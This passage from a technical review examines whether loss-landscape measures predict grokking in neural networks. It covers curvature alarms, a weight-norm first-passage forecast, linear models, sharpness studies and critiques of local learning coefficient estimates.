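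In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) applied the same alarm thresholds to two new tasks. SCAN, which translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, used a network with about 1.5 million weights. Dyck, which tracks how deeply brackets are nested, used one with about 150,000. On SCAN, 12 of 13 runs generalised, and the alarm came first in 11 of them. The twelfth generalised without an alarm, so an alarm is not strictly necessary. On Dyck, 15 of 16 runs generalised. The table of individual runs lists an early alarm for all 15, although the text also gives the number as 14.

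Keeping the thresholds fixed on new tasks makes these results more convincing, but the alarm gives little indication of when a run will generalise. The table lists steps for three seeds in each setting, in the same order in both columns.

| Task and learning rate | Alarm | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,000; 1,500; 1,500 | 1,800; 16,000; 4,000 |
| Dyck, 0.0001 | 13,500; 1,000; 9,000 | 29,000; 44,000; 32,000 |
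| Dyck, 0.001 | 200; 200; 200 | 2,900; 4,400; 7,500 |

In the second row, runs with later alarms generalised sooner. In the last row, the alarm came at step 200 in every run. Xu took a reading every 100 steps in those runs, so the reading at step 200 is one of the first three, which define the baseline.

### Why the lead grows with the length of the run

Xu summarises the SCAN results with a power law:

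lead = 0.149 × (time to generalise)^1.18

He found exponents of 1.13 for Dyck and 1.27 for modular arithmetic. Because both are above 1, the warning comes proportionally earlier in slower runs. He regards this as a general property of the transition and as useful for monitoring.

But an alarm that always went off at the same step would also produce an exponent above 1. If the alarm always came at step c, a run that generalised at step t would have a lead of t − c, which grows proportionally faster than t. With the alarm set to step 1,000 in all 11 SCAN runs, the fit gives an exponent of 1.21 and explains 98.5 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of the lead, compared with 99.0 per cent for the real alarm times. The close fit therefore comes almost entirely from differences in how long the networks took to generalise.

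The power law is also awkward to use as a forecast because its input is the time to generalisation, the very quantity to be predicted. For SCAN runs longer than about 40,000 steps, including a 115,000-step run used in the fit, the fitted lead exceeds the length of the run, which would put the alarm before training began.

### Changing the defect

The defect can be a useful predictor without causing the delay, but Xu also tested whether changing the defect changes the delay. In modular arithmetic, Xu pushed the weights along the direction in which the two step orders differ, with each push 50 to 500 times as long as an ordinary gradient step. All 27 runs still generalised at about the usual time, near step 3,200. Confining the gradient entirely to the 16 main directions of movement prevented generalisation, but so did confining it to 16 random directions. Partial confinement caused a clear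 delay only when it used the main directions.

On the other two tasks, Xu found that some disturbances did speed up generalisation. On Dyck, a single kick brought it forward from about step 2,900 to 1,500. On SCAN, a single kick prevented generalisation within the step budget, but with repeated noise the model generalised near step 8,500. Xu describes this as 32 per cent faster than the quickest normal run, but he gives the normal range as 9,500 to 17,500 steps, which would make it only 11 per cent faster.

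Suppressing movement outside the main directions delayed generalisation on Dyck to about step 4,500. Xu calls this 50 per cent slower, but the three ordinary Dyck runs at the same learning rate took 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500 steps. The delay is therefore within the normal variation between seeds. Kicks and noise also change the weights in many ways besides raising the defect, so even a real speed-up would not prove that the defect caused it.

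Both papers on the defect have the same single author and use the same definition and alarm rule. The second extends the first to new tasks and architectures, but it is not an independent replication.

### A forecast from the size of the weights

The most precise published forecast of when a network will generalise does not measure curvature at all. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, use the squared norm of the weights, V, and assume that the network generalises when V first falls below a threshold V*. Weight decay alone would shrink V at a rate of about 2ηλ per step. With AdamW the shrinking is slower, and the preprint covers this with a correction factor κ:

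delay ≈ ln(V_fit / V*) / (2κηλ)

Here V_fit is the squared norm when training accuracy first reaches 99 per cent. Apart from κ, this is the formula from *Omnigrok* written in terms of the squared norm.

In one-layer transformers, κ was typically 0.24, so the weights shrank about four times more slowly than under decay alone. For the forecasts, Truong and colleagues used κ = 0.252 and V* = 2,501, which they took from ten runs with a learning rate of 0.001, a decay of 1 and arithmetic modulo 97. In this setting, the transformer's weight norm was about 109 once it had fitted the data, so V_fit was about 11,900. The formula predicts a delay of ln(4.75) / 0.000504, or about 3,100 steps. In a separate comparison with the same main settings, the transformers fitted the data near step 200 and generalised near step 3,000.

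They then kept the two constants fixed and predicted the delay in other runs:

| Test runs | Number | Average error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New learning rates and decay strengths | 26 | 17.7 |
| Also fully connected networks | 34 | 18.0 |
| Also other moduli | 46 | 23.3 |

The delays in the first row span a factor of 41, so an error of 17.7 per cent is small. It is also close to the variation of about 20 per cent between runs that differ only in their random seed. The forecast can be made as soon as the network has fitted its data, and it needs only the sum of the squared weights.

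The predictions are less certain to hold when something other than the learning rate or decay strength changes. Four of the ten calibration runs used fully connected networks, so results on these networks do not test transfer to a new architecture. The averages in the table imply an error of about 38 per cent for the 12 runs with other moduli, and the error was 67 per cent for arithmetic modulo 53. The value of κ was 0.37 for one kind of two-layer transformer and 0.175 for another, so using the wrong value would change the predicted delay by a factor of about two.

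The weight norm may also contribute little to the forecast. Truong and colleagues found that V*/V_fit is fairly stable within an architecture, varying by about 14 per cent in the one-layer transformer. The logarithm in the formula is then nearly constant, and the predicted delay is roughly a constant divided by ηλ. A researcher could calculate that before training starts, so measuring the norm helps only to the extent that it improves on this simpler rule.

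### Limits of the first-passage law

Truong and colleagues tested the law only on runs that generalised, so it predicts when a network will generalise but not whether it will. It gives a finite delay for any network with weight decay and V_fit above V*, including networks that never generalise. The law also does not apply to the networks trained with StableMax, whose weights grew as they generalised late.

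Their interventions support a role for shrinking weights, but not for the norm alone. All three ordinary runs generalised. The three runs with the norm held fixed after fitting did not generalise within 30,000 steps, and neither did the three with weight decay switched off. In three more runs they multiplied all the weights by 0.9 as soon as the network had fitted its data. This cuts V by 19 per cent, which by the formula should bring generalisation forward by about 420 steps, but the median run generalised 80 steps later, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 353 steps earlier to 419 later. Three runs are too few for a firm conclusion.

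The preprint's explanation is that the weights must also change direction. After fitting the data, the weights turned by about 47 degrees in the six runs that generalised, but by only about 12 degrees in the six that did not. Multiplying all the weights by 0.9 leaves their direction unchanged, so it would not make this turn happen sooner. The proof that a minimum angle is necessary treats the network as nearly linear around the fitted weights. In the preprint's worst-case estimate, the error from this approximation could be about 1,450, which is larger than the typical margin of 800 that the proof relies on. The measured angles therefore support the explanation better than the proof does.

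Truong and colleagues suggest that the Hessian could explain why κ differs between architectures. They argue that if Adam's running average of squared gradients tracks the Hessian's diagonal, networks with flatter loss surfaces should shrink faster. They have not measured the Hessian to test this, so the link between their law and curvature remains a conjecture.

### What a fair comparison needs

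To compare forecasts fairly, researchers need to fix the alarm threshold and the definition of generalisation before looking at the results. In some of the Dyck runs, the lead depended heavily on the definition. In one run, the alarm came 400 steps before test accuracy first reached 95 per cent and 2,700 steps before the first of three consecutive readings of at least 98 per cent. For another seed, the leads were 800 and 7,300 steps.

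Testing on new tasks is also essential, because a signal that looks general can fail on the next task. On modular arithmetic and Dyck, the share of the weights' movement along the main direction began to fall before generalisation, but on SCAN it kept rising during and after generalisation. On modular arithmetic, one singular value of certain attention matrices became dominant before generalisation, whereas on SCAN and Dyck this happened afterwards.

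A false alarm is a warning in a run that does not generalise. Xu reports no false positives because none of six controls without weight decay generalised, but the relevant number is how many of those controls set off the alarm. Controls should also have the same weight decay as the successful runs, since otherwise the decay setting alone could separate the two groups. The two arithmetic operations that failed with a decay of 1 are therefore better controls. Control runs should also be long. In the arithmetic experiments, one of 12 controls without weight decay generalised at step 41,700, and it would have looked like a failure if the run had ended sooner.

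Researchers should then test whether a curvature measure predicts better than a baseline that uses the learning rate, weight decay, share of training data, weight norm and training loss. Including training loss is especially important for the commutator defect, which can rise merely because gradients shrink. Researchers could fit one forecast with these quantities and another that adds curvature, then compare their errors on runs not used to fit either.

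A stricter test would be to predict which of several random seeds will generalise first when every setting is the same. The learning rate and weight decay would not distinguish these runs, so the forecast would have to use measurements from each run. Given the variation of about 20 per cent between seeds, a curvature measure could improve on the first-passage law, but testing this would require far more than the three seeds per setting common in these experiments.

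## Why can local measures miss the difference between memorising and generalising?

A curvature measure can improve such forecasts only if it contains information about how the network handles unseen data. In some models it contains none. One is the two-weight linear regression model that generalised late while drifting along a valley. Let its output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with one training example (inputs (1, 0), target 1) and one test example (inputs (0, 1), target 0). With squared error, the losses are

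training loss = ½(w₁ − 1)² and test loss = ½w₂²

so each weight affects only one of them. Let w₁ start at 0 and w₂ at 3, with a weight decay of 0.001 and very small steps. As before, the training loss quickly fixes w₁ and only weight decay moves w₂, which follows 3e^(−0.001t).

| Time | Training loss | Test loss | Eigenvalues of the training Hessian | Squared weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1 and 0 | 9.0 |
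| 10 | 0.0000005 | 4.41 | 1 and 0 | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000005 | 0.61 | 1 and 0 | 2.2 |
| 2,300 | 0.0000005 | 0.045 | 1 and 0 | 1.1 |

The test loss takes about 2,300 time units to fall a hundredfold, and the Hessian stays constant throughout. The gradient of the training loss does not depend on w₂ either, and all higher derivatives are zero. Any measurement of the training loss around the weights therefore gives the same result before and after the model generalises.

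The weight norm changes, but it would change in exactly the same way if the test target were 3 and the model were getting worse.

### Late generalisation in linear models

In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that larger linear models also generalise late. They studied ridge regression (linear regression with weight decay) in models with more features than training examples. In their simplest case, where the correct output is always zero, the training error falls at a rate that depends on the Hessian's smallest positive eigenvalue. With high probability, the test error falls no faster than (1 − ηλ)²ᵗ after t steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the weight decay.

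Their main experiments used 100 training examples, 1,000 features, a learning rate of 1 and a decay of 0.0001. For random inputs of this size, their bounds imply that the model fits the training data before about step 1,500, while the test error stays above 0.01 until at least step 12,000. The Hessian has at most 100 positive eigenvalues, so at least 900 directions are exactly flat, and most of the lasting test error lies in those directions.

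The proof requires the targets to be an exact linear function of the features. Xu and colleagues warn that without this condition, a very small weight decay may prevent generalisation altogether. In two-layer ReLU networks trained to output zero, the delay depended on the settings in a similar way.

A direction with a zero eigenvalue in the training Hessian may or may not affect test predictions. If we add a third weight, w₃, to the two-weight model, and its input is zero in every example, seen or unseen, the training Hessian has zero eigenvalues for both w₂ and w₃, but only w₂ affects test predictions. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) separates these cases for all linear models. Its "grokking subspace" contains the directions that leave every training prediction unchanged but alter predictions elsewhere, and only movement within it contributes to the slow fall in test loss.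 Finding this subspace requires information about the wider data that the training loss does not contain.

Kim also calculates the delay for gradient descent with momentum β:

steps ≈ ((1 − β) / ηλ) ln(s / ε)

Here s is the initial size of the weights' component in the grokking subspace, and ε is the size at which the model counts as having generalised. With β = 0.9, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, this component shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 1,000 steps if the weight decay is part of the gradient and so passes through the momentum. If the optimiser applies the decay directly to the weights, the same shrinkage takes about 10,000 steps. The delay can therefore differ tenfold between two runs on the same training loss surface.

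On modular addition, the delay was almost exactly proportional to (1 − β)/ηλ, with a fitted exponent of 1.01. However, the theory covers nonlinear networks only near a fixed reference point. Kim lists several things it leaves out, including generalisation without weight decay, the learning of new features and the abrupt rise in accuracy.

A constant Hessian can still help to predict the length of the delay. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, trained linear models on random inputs without weight decay. If there are more examples than input dimensions, no direction is exactly flat, but some have very little curvature and so learn slowly. Let r be the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. The gap between fitting and generalising is then approximately

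ln(1 / (1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²)

At a learning rate of 0.01, this is about 720 steps for r = 0.5 and 56,000 for r = 0.9. The smallest eigenvalue, which is proportional to (1 − √r)², gives most of this information before training starts. But it never changes, so it cannot show that generalisation has begun.

When r exceeds 1, some directions are exactly flat, and without weight decay a fraction 1 − 1/r of the initial test loss always remains. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes a model in which late generalisation can also occur without weight decay, but regularisation determines whether the model can reach a given test target.

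The sudden rise in accuracy in these models comes from the scoring rule. Levi and colleagues count a prediction as correct when its squared error is below a threshold. With an allowed error of 0.3, this rule makes the two-weight model's test accuracy jump from 0 to 100 per cent at about time 2,300. Nothing special happens to w₂ at that moment, so a curvature measure has no event to detect.

### Changing the curvature without changing the network

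In nonlinear networks the Hessian changes during training, but some of its changes are unrelated to the function the network computes. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) bases its rescaling objection on this. The objection applies to networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a unit's input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. So multiplying all the weights and biases entering a hidden layer by c, and dividing the weights leaving it by c, doesn't change the network's function.

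The Hessian does not stay the same. Let T₁ and T₂ be the contributions of the incoming and outgoing weights to the trace. Moving an incoming weight by a given amount now has 1/c times its earlier effect, so its curvature falls by a factor of c², while the curvature of an outgoing weight rises by c². The new trace is

T₁/c² + c²T₂

With T₁ = 50 and T₂ = 2, the trace is 52 before rescaling, 200.5 for c = 10 and about 20,000 for c = 100. Rescaling can therefore make a network that generalises well sharper than any given memorising network.

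However, rescaling cannot make a network arbitrarily flat, because the trace is never below 2√(T₁T₂), which is 20 in this example. The objection therefore disproves the claim that networks that generalise well must have a low trace, but showing that a flat network can generalise badly requires a different example. The two-weight linear model provides one, since it is exactly as flat at w₂ = 3 as at w₂ = 0.

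Ordinary training may also never reach the extreme rescalings. In the product model, with very small steps, a² − b² stays constant without weight decay and shrinks when weight decay is used. Large differences in scale must therefore be present at the start or come from something else, such as large steps. The objection is strongest against a universal law linking curvature to test accuracy. It is weaker as an explanation of why curvature changes within one run.

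Researchers have responded with measures that such rescalings do not change. Relative flatness, for example, stays the same when individual neurons are rescaled or the features are rotated. In the two-weight linear model, it equals the squared weight norm multiplied by the Hessian trace. The curvature is constant, with a trace of 1, so relative flatness falls from 9.8 to 1.1 as the model generalises only because the weight norm shrinks. If the test target were 3, it would fall by the same amount while the test prediction got worse.

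This example is consistent with the theory that Han and colleagues rely on, because they require the training features to represent the wider data, and that requirement fails here since x₂ is zero in every training example. The example still shows the limit of invariance, which removes irrelevant differences between networks but adds no information about unseen data. Invariance to rescaling also does not remove the effect of confidence on curvature.

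### What comparisons of many networks found

These examples show what is possible, but comparisons of separately trained networks test how often curvature and generalisation are related in practice. Early results were encouraging. In 2020 work by Jiang and colleagues, cited by Han and colleagues, flatness measures often outperformed measures based on weight norms or prediction margins.

In 2023, however, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues found that sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation, using versions of sharpness that adjust for the size of each weight. Their paper, *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, covers networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, as well as fine-tuned image and language models. Sharpness was more closely related to training settings such as the learning rate, and in several cases the sharper networks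 did better on data that differed from the training data.

The connection with the learning rate is unsurprising, because at the edge of stability the learning rate largely determines the sharpness, with higher rates giving flatter networks. If a higher rate also improves generalisation for some other reason, flatter networks will appear to generalise better, and if it harms generalisation, they will appear to generalise worse.

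Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied two-layer ReLU networks more theoretically in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*. They found that whether the flattest networks generalised depended on the data and architecture. In some settings, they always did. In others, some of the flattest networks memorised, and training that minimised sharpness failed to generalise. In a third group, some of the flattest networks also memorised, but training that minimised sharpness still found a solution that generalised, so something besides sharpness must have influenced which solution it found.

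Tuci and colleagues take such results to mean that sharpness is neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting good generalisation. But they also cite 2024 work on low-rank matrix recovery, which means reconstructing a table with a simple underlying pattern from limited data. There, minimising the Hessian trace does select the true solution. Flatness can apparently be a useful criterion when the problem's structure links it to the right kind of simplicity.

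Later work has not restored a general rule linking flatness to generalisation. The grokking experiments of 2025 and 2026 compare networks with the same architecture and data, which removes some confounding. Yet Harwani's flattest networks failed to generalise, and in one language model trained with AdamW, greater sharpness accompanied a smaller generalisation gap. Researchers have therefore turned to richer descriptions of the loss surface, such as the sharpness dimension. Another approach is to measure the volume of low-loss weights, which can depend on more than second derivatives.

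### When the second derivative is zero

The losses x² and x⁴ both have a minimum at zero. The second derivative there is 2 for x² and 0 for x⁴, the same as for a constant loss. When the Hessian is zero along a direction, it therefore does not show whether the loss eventually rises in that direction.

The losses x² and x⁴ differ in how far one can move from the minimum before the loss exceeds a small tolerance ε. The low-loss interval has width 2ε^½ for x² and 2ε^¼ for x⁴.

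| Loss | Second derivative at 0 | Width at ε = 0.0001 | Width at ε = 0.00000001 | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 2 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | ½ |
| 100x² | 200 | 0.002 | 0.00002 | ½ |
| x⁴ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.02 | ¼ |
| Constant | 0 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 |

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is this exponent, extended to many dimensions. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the lowest value. As ε shrinks,

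V(ε) ≈ c ε^LLC (ln(1/ε))^(m − 1)

where c is a constant and m is a whole number, usually 1. A minimum with d curved directions and no flat ones has an LLC of d/2. Flat or nearly flat directions lower it, so twice the LLC works as an effective number of weights.

This effective number can be far smaller than the actual one. Cullen and colleagues prove this for networks that square the input to each hidden unit. With four inputs, 100 hidden units and one output, such a network has 601 weights and biases. But it can compute only quadratic functions of its four inputs, which have 15 coefficients. Its LLC at a solution that uses all four input dimensions is therefore 7.5, and adding more hidden units doesn't change this.

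Minima like x⁴ also occur in real networks. Suppose a network fits its data exactly and has a hidden unit whose incoming weight a and outgoing weight b are both zero. Moving both away from zero adds a term proportional to ab to the output, so the loss rises in proportion to (ab)². All second derivatives with respect to a and b are zero there, but the unit still adds ½ to the LLC if nothing else can cancel its output.

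The LLC also stays the same under rescaling, and more generally under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. In the product model, it is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although sharpness differs fiftyfold between them.

A drawback of this invariance is that the LLC ignores how strongly a direction curves. The losses x² and 100x² both have the exponent ½. In extreme cases, the minimum with the higher LLC can be much wider in practice. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the loss 0.000001x² has a low-loss width of 20, a hundred times that of x⁴. Only at tolerances below 10⁻¹² is x⁴ wider.

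The local learning coefficient (LLC) doesn't solve the problem of the two-weight linear model either. In that model, the LLC of the training loss is half the rank of the Hessian, so it is ½ at every point on the valley floor. The same argument applies to any linear model with squared error. The LLC can distinguish memorising from generalising solutions only when the training loss has a different shape around each.

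### The LLC and the trace during grokking

Cullen and colleagues looked for such a difference in 100 networks trained on addition modulo 53 from different random seeds. Each network had 1,024 hidden units with squared activations and learned from 40 per cent of the 2,809 possible sums. They estimated the LLC from the training data alone and estimated the Hessian trace with 100 random probes.

Unlike in the linear model, both measures changed with generalisation. While training accuracy stayed near perfect, the LLC and the trace rose and then fell, peaking before test accuracy rose. Once test accuracy stopped improving, the LLC kept falling until it levelled off, but the trace began to rise again. The LLC followed a similar curve with other moduli, widths, learning rates and strengths of weight decay.

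Growing confidence cannot explain the fall in the trace, because the loss was squared error. The weights could still have changed in scale, and plotting each layer's norm would show whether they did.

The later split suggests that a rising trace need not mean worse generalisation. Cullen and colleagues propose that continued training, influenced by weight decay, simplifies the network further while sharpening its remaining active directions. But the role of weight decay is doubtful at these settings. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.00001, stochastic gradient descent or AdamW shrinks the weights by one part in a billion per step, or about 0.1 per cent over the roughly 900,000 steps of a standard run. Decay could matter more if it were added to the gradient before Adam rescales it.

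As with the averaged curves for relative flatness, the average over 100 seeds may hide the order of events in individual runs. Measuring the gap between the peak and the onset in each run would be more informative.

### Do the formulas support the ranking of basins?

Cullen and colleagues interpret grokking as a move from a memorising basin with a higher LLC to a generalising basin with a lower one. They also derive formulas for the LLC of each kind of solution in terms of the modulus p and the number of hidden units K. The values for p = 53 and K = 1,024 are as follows.

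| Solution | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising, lower bound | ½p(2p − 1) | 2,782.5 |
| Memorising, upper bound | ½pK | 27,136 |
| Generalising, generic value | ½K(3p − 1) | 80,896 |

These values give the opposite ranking. The generic value for generalising networks is about three times the upper bound for memorising ones at any width, because (3p − 1)/p is nearly 3. The generic value is also close to 81,408, half the total number of weights, which is the LLC of a minimum with no flat directions.

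Part of the difference arises because the memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen and includes only the second layer's weights, whereas the generalising formula includes the weights of both layers. A fair comparison would include the same weights in each case.

The generic value is also too high for this task. There are 2,809 possible inputs with 53 outputs each, so the loss depends on only 148,877 numbers. At a generic point with zero loss, the LLC cannot exceed half that number, about 74,400. The formula exceeds this limit because it counts every change to the network's quadratic functions. Each input has 53 positions for each of its two numbers, with a single 1 in each set of 53 and zeros elsewhere. Terms that multiply two different positions for the same number are therefore always zero, so changing their coefficients doesn't affect the loss.

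The limit is lower still on the training set alone. With about 1,124 examples, the loss depends on about 59,600 numbers, so a generic point with zero training loss has an LLC of at most about 29,800. This limit is the same for networks that memorise and networks that generalise. Any difference between them must come from special structure in the trained solution, which a generic formula leaves out.

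Cullen and colleagues describe 80,896 as a reference value and note that a trained network may effectively use fewer distinct units, in which case they replace K in the formula with the number of distinct units. The generalising value falls below the upper memorising bound if that number is at most 343, and below the lower bound if it is at most 35. Counting the distinct units in the trained networks would directly test whether it falls below either bound. Even with that count, the replacement is valid only if the loss surface is regular around the solution. Unused units can violate that condition because, as in the example with a and b, they may still add to the LLC.

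The experiments do not settle the question either. Networks of every width generalised, but their final LLC grew in proportion to the width. Cullen and colleagues take this as evidence that a wide network is not simply a narrow one with redundant units. The number of distinct units could still be a fixed fraction of the width, such as a quarter, which would fit both the linear growth and the proposed ranking. Linear growth is also weak support for the formula, because the upper memorising bound and the total number of weights, 3pK, also grow in proportion to p and K.

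The case for a lower LLC after generalisation therefore rests on the measured curves, and hence on how well the estimator works.

### What the estimator measures

Nobody can compute the volume of low-loss weights directly in a space with 162,816 dimensions. The usual estimator instead starts from the trained weights and takes a noisy random walk that favours low loss. It then computes

estimated LLC = nβ × (average loss along the walk − loss at the start)

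where n is the number of training examples and β sets how strongly the walk favours low loss. An additional pull of strength γ keeps the walk near its starting point.

This pull makes the estimate depend on the size of the curvature, which the true LLC ignores. In a direction with curvature h, the loss is ½hx², and a long walk has an average squared distance of 1/(nβh + γ) from the start. The direction therefore contributes

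½ × nβh / (nβh + γ)

to the estimate, although its true contribution is ½. Cullen and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 5. At these settings, a direction with curvature 1 contributes 0.43, and one with curvature 0.01 contributes only 0.028.

If the loss curves weakly in most directions, the LLC estimate is roughly nβ/2γ times the Hessian trace, or three times the trace at these settings. The close agreement between the LLC and the trace during grokking may therefore come partly from the estimator rather than from two independent properties of the network.

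The same formula can produce the later split. Suppose ten directions sharpen from a curvature of 10 to 20, while 1,000 others flatten from 0.05 to 0.01. The trace rises by 60, because the sharp directions add 100 and the flatter ones subtract 40. The estimated LLC falls by about 87, because the flatter directions contribute less, while each sharp direction was already contributing almost its maximum of ½. This is consistent with the suggestion that a few directions sharpen as the rest of the network becomes simpler. But the example uses only second derivatives, so the split shows that the trace is an incomplete summary of the Hessian, not that the Hessian itself is insufficient. Measuring the full spectrum at the same checkpoints would help to decide between these possibilities.

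The estimate also depends on the length of the walk. Cullen and colleagues used a step size of 0.0001, with 100 initial steps and 600 recorded ones. In the standard form of the algorithm, the walk needs thousands of steps at this size to reach its long-run average in weakly curved directions. It may therefore stop while it is still spreading out, which lowers the estimate.

When one study applied different settings to the same trained network, the estimates varied by orders of magnitude. The study concludes that researchers should keep the settings fixed and compare only relative values. Settings differ widely between studies, however. For another network trained on addition modulo 53, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) used a step size 30 times larger and nβ = 2, chosen by a grid search. The settings in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other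 phase transitions* (2025) varied even between its own experiments and needed tuning to keep the calculation numerically stable.

Even with fixed settings, estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) can be misleading within a run. The estimator assumes that it starts at a local minimum, but the weights of a network that is about to generalise are still changing. If the estimator's random walk finds lower loss nearby, the average loss falls and so does the estimate. A drop in the estimated LLC near the onset of generalisation might therefore reflect a downhill route rather than a simpler basin.

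### Statistical preference and training time

Knowing the LLC exactly would still not let us predict when a network will generalise. The theory behind it concerns Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights instead of following one network through training. If two basins have the same training loss, the ratio of their probabilities is roughly n raised to the difference in their LLCs, where n is the number of examples. With 1,124 examples, lowering the LLC by 1 makes a basin about 1,100 times as probable.

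This approximation holds when the number of examples, n, is large compared with the LLC, which is far from true here. The same theory predicts an expected test error of approximately LLC/n, which is about 2.5 for the lower memorising bound of 2,782.5 and 72 for the generic generalising value. A network that always outputs zero has a squared-error loss of 0.5. The dataset is therefore much too small for these formulas to predict the test error, and the predicted preference between basins is equally uncertain.

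The link to training is also incomplete. Cullen and colleagues point out that, under certain assumptions, stochastic gradient descent behaves like a random walk that samples weights according to their Bayesian probability. The randomness comes from the choice of batches, so the argument does not cover networks that generalise late when trained on the full training set at every step.

Even with noise, a strong preference for one solution doesn't mean the network will reach it quickly. The LLC describes the volume around each solution, not the length of the path between them or the height of any barrier on the way. Cullen and colleagues accept this and leave the question of when a network moves to experiments.

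To study timing, the researchers varied the learning rate. They measured the severity of grokking as the average gap between training and test accuracy over a run, and set it to zero for runs that ended with less than 95 per cent test accuracy. Higher learning rates reduced both the severity and the peak LLC. The researchers suggest that larger steps steer the network away from regions with a high LLC. A simpler explanation is that larger steps make everything happen sooner. If a network fits its data almost at once and generalises 60 per cent of the way through a run, its severity is about 0.6. Doubling the learning rate could leave the weights' path unchanged but halve the number of epochs needed, which would halve the severity to 0.3. Comparing runs at equal values of learning rate multiplied by epochs would show whether the learning rate changes the path itself or only how fast the weights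 follow it.
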